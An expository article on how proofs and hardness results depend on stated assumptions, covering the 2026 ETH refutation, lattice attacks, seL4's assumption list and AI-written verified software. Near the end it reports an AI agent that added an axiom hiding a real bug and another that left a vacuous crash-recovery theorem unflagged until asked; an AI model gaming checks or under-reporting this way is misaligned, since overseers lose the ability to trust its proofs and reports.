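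*How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) showed a failure in a standard proof protocol. The protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a circuit, a fixed network of simple arithmetic steps, has produced a certain output. Blockchain projects use such proofs to avoid repeating long computations. In the interactive version, the verifier sends random questions after the prover has committed to its data. A method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986 removes the interaction. The prover instead computes each question by applying a hash function to the messages so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover could not plan for the questions in advance.

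The attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function. The circuit can then compute the question in advance and adjust its output so that a false claim passes that one check. This is impossible in the random oracle model, because a random oracle has no program for a circuit to contain. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that such a circuit exists for every choice of hash function. They also showed that, for any circuit and any desired output, a cheating prover can build a second circuit that computes the same function, together with an accepted proof that the second circuit gives the desired output.

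For more than thirty years, the main evidence for the random oracle premise was that only artificial schemes had failed. Designers can block this particular attack by choosing a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. That adds a condition the original proof did not need to state, because every circuit in the random oracle model satisfied it automatically.

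## Complexity theory in 2026: one assumption refuted, another proved

Cryptographers assume that a problem is hard in order to protect a message. Complexity theorists, who study how much computing time problems need, make similar assumptions to show that other problems are hard too. Their guarantee is a lower bound, the claim that no algorithm solves a given problem in less than a stated time. They can rarely prove one without an assumption. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody has even proved that any problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input.

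In October 2026, AI models refuted one assumption behind hundreds of these lower bounds and proved another. The papers had stated their assumptions, so researchers could start sorting the affected results at once. The day after the refutation became public, Pasin Manurangsi posted a revised version of one of the papers, based on a weaker hypothesis.

### 3-SAT and the two hypotheses

A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but the growth is still exponential.

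Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on its worst inputs with n variables. The strong version, SETH, covers k-SAT, where a clause may contain up to k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ⁿ steps, so any fixed saving over exhaustive search eventually becomes impossible as clauses get longer.

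SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes SETH. To see why, suppose that ETH is false, so that for every c > 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps. That would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT as well:

1. A theorem called the sparsification lemma splits a k-SAT formula into at most 2ᵟⁿ formulas on the same variables, each with at most Cn clauses. The original is satisfiable exactly when one of them is. We can make δ as small as we like, and C depends on δ and k but not on n.
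2. Extra variables break long clauses into clauses of three. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or y" together with "not y, or c or d". Each clause needs at most k − 3 extra variables, so each formula now has at most (1 + (k − 3)C)n variables.
3. The 3-SAT algorithm with c = δ/(1 + (k − 3)C) solves each formula in 2ᵟⁿ steps, so all of them together take about 2²ᵟⁿ.

With δ = 1/8, this solves k-SAT in about 2ⁿᐟ⁴ steps for every k. SETH implies that for some k, even 2ⁿᐟ² steps are too few, so SETH is false.

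### The refutation

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own independently. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For every fixed k, the algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable, and counts its solutions, in time

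(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n divided by √log n / log log n, up to a constant. That divisor grows without limit, though very slowly, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in the proof assistant Lean. Simpler proofs followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

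*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. It has three variables and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both clauses. Because the clauses share x₂, we cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces x₂ in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can choose. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of the line, −2, we can calculate the true count of 5 at T = 0. On large formulas the blends produce a curve of higher degree, and most of the difficulty is in choosing blends that split the formula at enough points without making the slopes require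 too much computation.

The algorithm is useless in practice. OpenAI's paper does not give the constant in the exponent, so Dias and Lima tried several. With a constant of 3, the general bound beats exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They then extracted the constants from the proof of OpenAI's best bound. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof does not guarantee a speed-up until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

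### Unsupported bounds and false ones

A lower bound derived from ETH may still be true now that ETH is false. Fortnow makes this point in Computational Complexity after listing some results that depended on the two hypotheses. But a few of the bounds are also false.

| Lower bound | Derived from | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest clique in a graph with n vertices takes 2ᶜⁿ steps for some c > 0 | ETH | False |
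| Finding a clique of k vertices takes time in which the exponent of n grows in proportion to k | ETH | No known algorithm breaks it |
| Finding two orthogonal vectors among n takes about n² steps | SETH | No known algorithm breaks it |
| Finding a dominating set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps, for k ≥ 3 | SETH | Still follows from a conjecture about orthogonal vectors |

A clique is a set of vertices all joined to each other. Swapping a graph's edges and non-edges turns each clique into an independent set, a set of vertices with no two joined, so finding one is the same problem as finding the other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that can be solved in subexponential time by translating them to 3-SAT. The translation gives each vertex a variable and each edge a clause that forbids choosing both its ends. A circuit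 that counts the chosen vertices adds only a constant times n more variables. The formula therefore has few enough variables for the new algorithm to run faster than 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0.

This does not help find a clique of fixed size k. Exhaustive search already finds one in about nᵏ steps, which for small k is far fewer than the new algorithm takes on a formula with n variables. Chukhin notes that a fast clique algorithm would have refuted ETH, but no known reduction turns the refutation of ETH into a fast clique algorithm.

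Two vectors of zeros and ones are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both. The orthogonal vectors conjecture generalizes this to k lists of n vectors, and states that choosing one vector from each list so that no position has a 1 in all of them takes about nᵏ steps. The conjecture used to follow from SETH but is now a separate assumption. Chukhin also proved a version of it without unproven assumptions, but only for circuits of fixed depth and for vectors somewhat longer than the conjecture requires. The resulting guarantee is narrower, since an ordinary program can do things that such circuits cannot.

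The new algorithm does not help with some well-known problems. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum and the Travelling Salesman Problem, which need too many variables when translated into 3-SAT.

### Bounds that had already moved to a weaker hypothesis

Some researchers had worried about SETH before it was refuted. In *Circuits and Backdoors*, Lampis (2024) wrote that not everyone believed it and that it seemed "too strong" for the lower bounds people derived from it. The paper proposed several weaker replacements.

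The most useful replacements concern treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to being a tree. To turn a formula into a graph, we join any two variables that share a clause. If the graph has treewidth w, an algorithm can solve the formula in about 2ʷ steps times a polynomial by sweeping across the graph and storing only which settings of a small set of boundary variables still work. The treewidth version of SETH, or tw-SETH, is the assumption that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the 2 in 2ʷ to a smaller constant.

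The new algorithm does not affect this hypothesis because its running time depends on the number of variables. For a formula with a million variables and treewidth 1,000, the sweep takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. OpenAI's bound for the same formula has an exponent of about 700,000, even with a hidden constant of 1.

tw-SETH also has several other hypotheses behind it. Lampis (2026), in *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*, a talk from June, showed how it follows from the conjecture about orthogonal vectors. Writing down a choice of one vector from each of k lists takes k log₂ n variables, and the formula that checks the choice has treewidth of about the same size. If an algorithm could solve it in 1.9ʷ steps, it would find the vectors in about n^(0.93k) steps, which the conjecture rules out. The talk's main theorem adds a further source of support, the hypothesis that the standard algorithm for k-SUM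 is optimal. In k-SUM, the task is to choose one number from each of k lists so that they add up to zero, and the standard method takes about nᵏᐟ² steps.

In November, Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) reported in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* that tw-SETH also follows from CNF-SETH, which is SETH without a limit on clause length. CNF-SETH is weaker than SETH, and nobody has refuted it, since the new algorithms work only for a fixed k. Lampis and others had weakened the assumption behind many of the older treewidth bounds before anyone knew that SETH was false, so those bounds still have support with no change to their wording. For example, colouring a graph with q colours, for q ≥ 3, still takes about qʷ steps if tw-SETH is true.

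### Bounds that moved afterwards

Results based on ETH needed a new hypothesis, and Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed a candidate in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) proved that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. SH is the weaker assumption because ETH implies it. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because their exponent is n divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The exponent therefore stays above n^0.99, for example, once n is large enough.

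Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule for converting old results. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into a graph problem of size N, where N is about s². An algorithm that solved the graph problem in 2^(N^0.49) steps would solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98), which SH rules out. So a proof that used to exclude every exponent growing more slowly than √N now excludes N^c for every constant c below 0.5. By this rule, many ETH-based bounds still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

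The small loss matters in some cases because SH does not distinguish between exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor. In the k × k Clique problem, the vertices form a grid and the task is to find a clique with one vertex in each row. Exhaustive search has an exponent of about k log k. ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce this exponent by more than a constant factor, but SH does not rule out an exponent proportional to k.

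Stefan Szeider proposed keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis. For k × k Clique itself, this assumption restates the guarantee, a practice Goldwasser and Kalai criticized in cryptography. The hypothesis is more useful elsewhere because it implies other bounds, including the one in the table above for finding a clique of k vertices.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, weakened the assumption further, to FPT ≠ W[1]. This standard hypothesis states that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in an n-vertex graph in F(k)·nᶜ steps, where F is a computable function and c is a constant independent of k. Szeider's hypothesis implies it, but the converse is not known. Molter recovered many of the old bounds from FPT ≠ W[1], several with the logarithmic factor intact. But these versions exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large an input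 must be before a given saving appears.

Both rescues therefore changed the guarantee as well as the assumption, whereas the treewidth results kept exactly the bounds they had before. A table that recorded only "ETH replaced by SH" would omit what was lost.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, three weeks before ETH was refuted. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), they included a Lean-formalised proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another widely used assumption.

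A unique game is a set of variables, each taking one of q values, with constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If every constraint can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the consequences. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard if a few constraints have to fail. More precisely, he conjectured that for every δ > 0 there is a q for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell games where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − δ of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

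Many results about approximation depended on this conjecture. One concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. A simple method repeatedly picks an edge that the set doesn't touch yet and adds both its ends, which gives a set at most twice the smallest size. Khot and Oded Regev showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant factor below two. Ruling out an efficient algorithm with such a guarantee also requires P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm.

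The proof removed the conjecture from the assumptions of every result that had relied on it, all at once. The bound for Vertex Cover used to need two assumptions and now needs only P ≠ NP. Nobody had to revise the old papers or weaken their bounds, unlike after ETH was refuted. The Lean version of the proof matters because these results now depend on the proof being correct, and a proof checker is designed to catch errors like those in Rompel's paper.

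### What the experts expected

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that assumptions such as SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture were quite strong and that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. The forecast was reasonable, since SETH lasted more than ten years after that. But it grouped SETH, which turned out to be false, with the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true.

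Much of the evidence for SETH was that skilled people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. This is real evidence, but its strength depends on who has tried and with what tools, and it can weaken for many hypotheses at once. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted the hyperclique hypothesis and lists others that had recently been disproved. One was the 3SUM hypothesis, that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Chukhin reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved the problem in about n^1.9992 steps for integers of polynomial size.

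That result is also relevant to tw-SETH, which Lampis had linked to the hardness of k-SUM, but it does not obviously break the link. Combining the k lists into three groups and using the new 3SUM algorithm takes about n^(0.67k) steps, which is slower than the standard nᵏᐟ². Still, anyone who had counted 3SUM, SETH and orthogonal vectors as three independent reasons for confidence would have overestimated how much support they had.

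*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* defends using such hypotheses to mark the current frontier of algorithms. On that view, a reduction is still useful after its hypothesis falls, because researchers learned from it which problem to attack first.

### Two attacks on lattice cryptography

In cryptography, an attack can matter long before it refutes an assumption in the theorists' sense. HAWK was a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another.

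In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found while working with one researcher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and the scheme had already survived two years of expert review. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security, so a key designed to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps would withstand about 2⁶⁴. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that depends on a different problem. HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

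The HAWK attack left the growth rate exponential but cut the concrete security margin so far that the designers gave up, whereas the ETH refutation disproved a claim about growth rates without changing any running time that anyone could measure. An entry in a table of assumptions would therefore need both the growth rate and how much computation the best known attack takes at the key sizes people use.

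Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one contains a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. An internal Claude model found all the results, with proofs checked in Lean. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

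A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for quantum-resistant key exchange and signatures, which also use structured lattices. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, and on 3 December the US standards agency NIST said that it remained confident in its standards. But the panel expects the attack to improve, so the assumptions about structured lattices have less support than they had in October.

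## Verified software: the seL4 list and the bugs outside the proofs

Cryptographers and complexity theorists make mathematical assumptions, which a theorem can settle. A guarantee about working software also depends on compilers, processors and what people want from the program, and because theorems can't settle all of that, some assumptions always remain. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, publish their assumptions, and comparing an older version of the list with the current one shows how much has changed since their first proof in 2009.

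### What a proof about a program covers

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ input pairs, so nobody can test them all, but a short proof can cover every pair.

People who rely on such a proof still have to trust the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

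The compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can introduce errors that are not in the source code, and a processor can behave differently from how its manual describes. A proof checker could also accept a faulty proof. But according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, checking a proof is easy for a computer, and the other assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

### The seL4 list since 2009

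A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Gernot Heiser, one of the creators of the seL4 kernel, reports in *seL4* (2026) that it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. seL4 runs in defence systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

In 2009 a research group in Sydney proved that seL4's C code does what its specification describes. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. *The Proof*, an archived page by the same group, Trustworthy Systems, gives more detail on the assumptions that remained once the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. The table compares them with the current list.

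| Assumption | What has to be true | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | They translate the C code correctly | Discharged on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V |
| Assembly | Hand-written low-level code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, down from 600 |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Nothing of substance |
| Hardware management | Looking after caches and stored address translations never affects what the kernel does | The current page adds that the proofs state these conditions in formal logic |
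| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state | Still assumed |
| Virtual memory | The makers found every condition under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | Nothing of substance |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that write to memory on their own are absent or well behaved | A further condition on drivers |
| Information side channels | The hardware model includes every route by which secrets can leak | Needed only since the confidentiality proof |

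Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the compiler from seL4's list of assumptions in 2013 by checking the one translation that produced the kernel. Proving the compiler correct would have been an enormous job, since GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines. A tool used a formal model of the Arm processor to turn the kernel's machine instructions into mathematical functions. Automatic solvers then compared each one with the C function it came from, as defined in the 2009 proof. The comparison would have failed if the compiler had mistranslated a function or handled ambiguous C differently from the proof.

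Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V as the processors the comparison covers, so the compiler's correctness is still an assumption on 64-bit Arm and x86. Compilers do make mistakes, and the release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026) mention a fix for a call that GCC 14.2 had mistranslated on RISC-V. The comparison also requires trusting two more programs, the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which its makers concede give less assurance than their proof assistants.

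Work on the boot code and caches has not shortened the list so far. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification, but the code has changed since. In 2018 Hira Syeda and Klein published a model of the processor's cache of recent address translations, with conditions under which a proof can safely ignore it, but hardware management is still on the list.

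The archived page also mentions work to eliminate the DMA assumption, using a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. The current page no longer mentions this work, and its DMA entry adds a further problem. On some processors, writing to a read-only device register can halt the system, so engineers have to verify any driver that could do this or wrap it in a verified component. Both pages have the same seven headings, so counting entries would not reveal the change.

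The side-channel entry is the clearest addition since 2009, and it came with a stronger guarantee. The 2009 proof covered only correct behaviour. Later proofs showed that programs cannot change data without permission (integrity) or learn it without permission (confidentiality). The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information can leak, and the makers say that it does not. The model leaves out timing, so it cannot represent a program that works out a secret from how long an operation takes. The entry therefore limits the confidentiality guarantee to the routes in the model.

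Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, made this limit more serious. Modern processors guess which way a program will branch and start executing that path early. After a wrong guess they discard the results but leave traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. The seL4 proofs remained valid because they had never covered timing. In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Heiser proposed a defence called time protection, in which the kernel gives each program its own part of the shared caches and clears the processor's other traces when it switches between programs. In March 2026 Heiser said the work on timing channels was still in progress.

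Some progress doesn't change the list of assumptions. Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by the middle of 2026, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the company Proofcraft has finished it. The guarantee now covers more machines under the same published assumptions. Heiser mentions elsewhere that the verification applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, but the list omits this condition.

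For one kind of assumption, the software can check that none are missing. *Which code is verified*, a thread on the seL4 forum, explains that the makers list the kernel's entry points once by hand. Every function that these call must then have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails, so none of them can be forgotten. Facts about the hardware have no such check, as the virtual memory entry makes clear: "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

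### A crash in a verified kernel

Version 16, released on 22 July 2026, fixed two faults that affected verified configurations. In the first, on 32-bit Arm processors, the kernel carried out cache maintenance on a page of memory without checking that the page was still mapped (that an address still led to it). A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by mapping a page, removing the table that led to it and then requesting maintenance. The proof treated cache maintenance as having no effect on the kernel's behaviour, so it did not require the check.

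The second fault was in the code that switches between threads. The kernel did not save and restore one processor register properly, so one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proofs also assume that context switching works correctly.

Heiser had written four months earlier that verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions. One of those assumptions, about cache management, was false. It had been listed since 2009, yet the crash was possible in every version before this one. The list showed where a fault could still be, but engineers had to check the assumptions to find it. The seL4 release notes describe validating assumptions as one of the aims of version 16.

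### Proving the layers underneath

The makers of seL4 argue that researchers could in theory eliminate every specific entry on the list, though combining the methods in one framework would be hard. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does much of this for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Its theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a model of an eight-core RISC-V computer with a disk, interrupts and power failures. The proof covers the boot code, the assembly code, stored address translations and DMA, and it does not depend on the compiler. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

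AI agents wrote most of the proof, which has 1.6 million lines for a kernel of 6,657 lines. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof still assumes that the proof checker Rocq works and that the model of the computer is right. In the model, each core's writes must reach the other cores in order, but the RISC-V standard also allows processors that reorder them.

The xv6 proof assumes less about low-level code than the seL4 proofs do, but it does not show that one program cannot read another's secrets or that programs keep making progress.

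Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs, one of them in the official RISC-V model, which their theorem assumes is correct. When a core uses a page of memory, it marks the page's entry in a table. The model did this by writing the entry back without checking whether another core had deleted it in the meantime, so a deleted entry could reappear. They noticed this bug because they could not complete part of their proof, and the model's developers confirmed the problem. An error that made the model simpler than a real processor would probably have made the proof easier, and so would have been harder to notice.

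### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy looked for violated assumptions in other people's proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, tested how the systems handled network and disk faults, and tested the verification tools. They found 16 bugs but no errors in the verified protocols.

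| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim: unverified code between the verified part and the operating system | 11 | Verdi's shim treated a failure to open a saved file as if the file did not exist, and lost data |
| Specification | 3 | IronFleet's specification did not ensure that each client request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

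Many of the violated assumptions were about the network or the file system. Chapar's proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but its shim used a protocol that allows duplicates. Most of the problems were where verified code met unverified code, which is a small part of what has to work. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that concentrates on these boundaries, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. It is therefore practical to begin testing a table of assumptions with the ones about these boundaries.

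An earlier study of compilers, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), had found a similar pattern. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr used Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

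One of the compilers was CompCert, for which Xavier Leroy had proved that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. It also found a flaw in CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. One instruction stores the size of a function's working memory in a 16-bit field, but the model set no limit on the number. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. The development version of CompCert from early 2011 was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith found no wrong translations, after about six processor-years of testing.

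### A secure handshake and a reused key

The most familiar failure of this kind affected Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Cryptographers had also analysed the encryption that follows, which combines each packet with a stream of pseudorandom bits computed from the key and a packet number. This encryption is secure only if no packet number is used twice with the same key.

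Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK in 2017. The laptop installs the key after the third message and starts sending encrypted packets. An attacker between the two devices blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again. The laptop then installs the same key a second time, which resets its packet number, so its next packets reuse the pseudorandom bits from earlier ones.

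If K is the repeated stream and P₁ and P₂ are two packets, the attacker sees P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, where ⊕ combines bits so that equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels K and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂. If the attacker can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a standard request, they can compute the second. Some Linux and Android devices were even less secure because they installed an all-zero key.

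KRACK did not contradict the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the key and both devices are who they claim to be. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proof did not model key installation, so it did not cover when a device should start using a key or how often it may install one. The security of the whole connection depended on an unstated assumption that a device never reinstalls a key already in use, and the fix was to make devices comply. A reviewer who compared the two sets of assumptions might have asked which part of the system kept packet numbers from repeating.

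### What Lean's list of axioms leaves out

The proof checker Lean can print part of a theorem's assumption set. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that the proof uses directly or indirectly. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. If the author left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. It also includes any axiom the proof uses that the author added.

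Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* is an example of this kind of disclosure. The company proved that one part of Binder, a Linux driver that passes messages between programs on Android, never crashes on any input. The proof has no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and one extra axiom, about a function that gives the size of a data type, so a reader who doubts the result knows to check that axiom. But the proof is about a Lean version of the driver, which the tools Charon and Aeneas produced from the original Rust code. The axiom list does not mention these tools, though a mistake in either could make the theorem describe a different program.

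Such lists matter more when AI writes the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that one agent, unable to prove a function correct, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a real bug. Rocq, like Lean, has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, and an added axiom would appear in its output.

A theorem's axiom list shows nothing about what the theorem means. The theorem based on the faulty sorting specification, for example, has a clean list. The list also omits conditions in the theorem's statement. If those conditions contradict each other, as the two claims about the warehouse robot's sensor did, Lean will accept any conclusion and report no unusual axioms.

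This happened in the xv6 project, where an agent revealed late in the work that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the machine always started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so there was never anything to recover. The agent had recorded the problem in a long list of details in its design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read it in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether any work was unfinished.

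Errors can also be in the software that runs a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in Lean. The tests found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof did not cover that code.

Checking that a theorem states what was intended is easiest in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one line, and anyone who knows what a power is can compare it with what Fermat wrote. A theorem about software also includes a model of the machine and a definition of correct behaviour. A proof about an AI system acting in the world would need a model of its surroundings too.

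Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing models. On the Ethereum Foundation's website, Gunton describes a project that Succinct Labs announced in October 2025 to verify the core parts of its virtual machine in Lean. The work established strong properties for some parts, but it had known limitations, and further gaps were found later.

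### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied machine-checked proof to far more software than any of these projects did. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that searches for bugs by feeding random inputs to small test programs, each of which calls part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem started from these tests and turned the expected result of each into a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than a hundred million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry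 Points* (2026), the work covered 239 of these tests and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian) reports that the proofs, which Rocq checked, have about 180 million lines.

The search for proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs. Where Claude had to change the code to complete a proof, the theorem applies to the corrected version.

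The guarantee comes with several stated conditions:

- the input is under 64 MB and enters through one of the 239 tests;
- the program runs in a single thread, as one file that contains all the library code it needs;
- the RISC-V processor and Linux behave as the model describes;
- the program has a fixed amount of memory.

These conditions exclude some common uses of the libraries. OpenNET lists multithreading, libraries that a program loads while running, and abnormal hardware behaviour as remaining sources of risk. A program may also call library functions that no test reaches. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing trusted components and the specifications of some targets it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. Outsiders can therefore inspect some of what the theorems assume.

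In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Because the proof relied on that description, it could not show whether the description was correct. To test this, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences turned out to be known edge cases.

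The conditions for the 123 libraries don't include the compiler because the proofs are about compiled RISC-V programs. But most laptops and phones use x86 or Arm processors, and their copies of a library are compiled separately. To apply the result there, a user must assume that both compilers preserved the relevant behaviour. Proofs about x86 programs would remove that assumption for x86 machines, though x86 instructions are harder to model. On 30 October, Leip (2026) presented a proof about an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. It covers a complete Linux process running a single compiled program.

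## Aviation and defence: assumption registers and the Boeing 737 MAX

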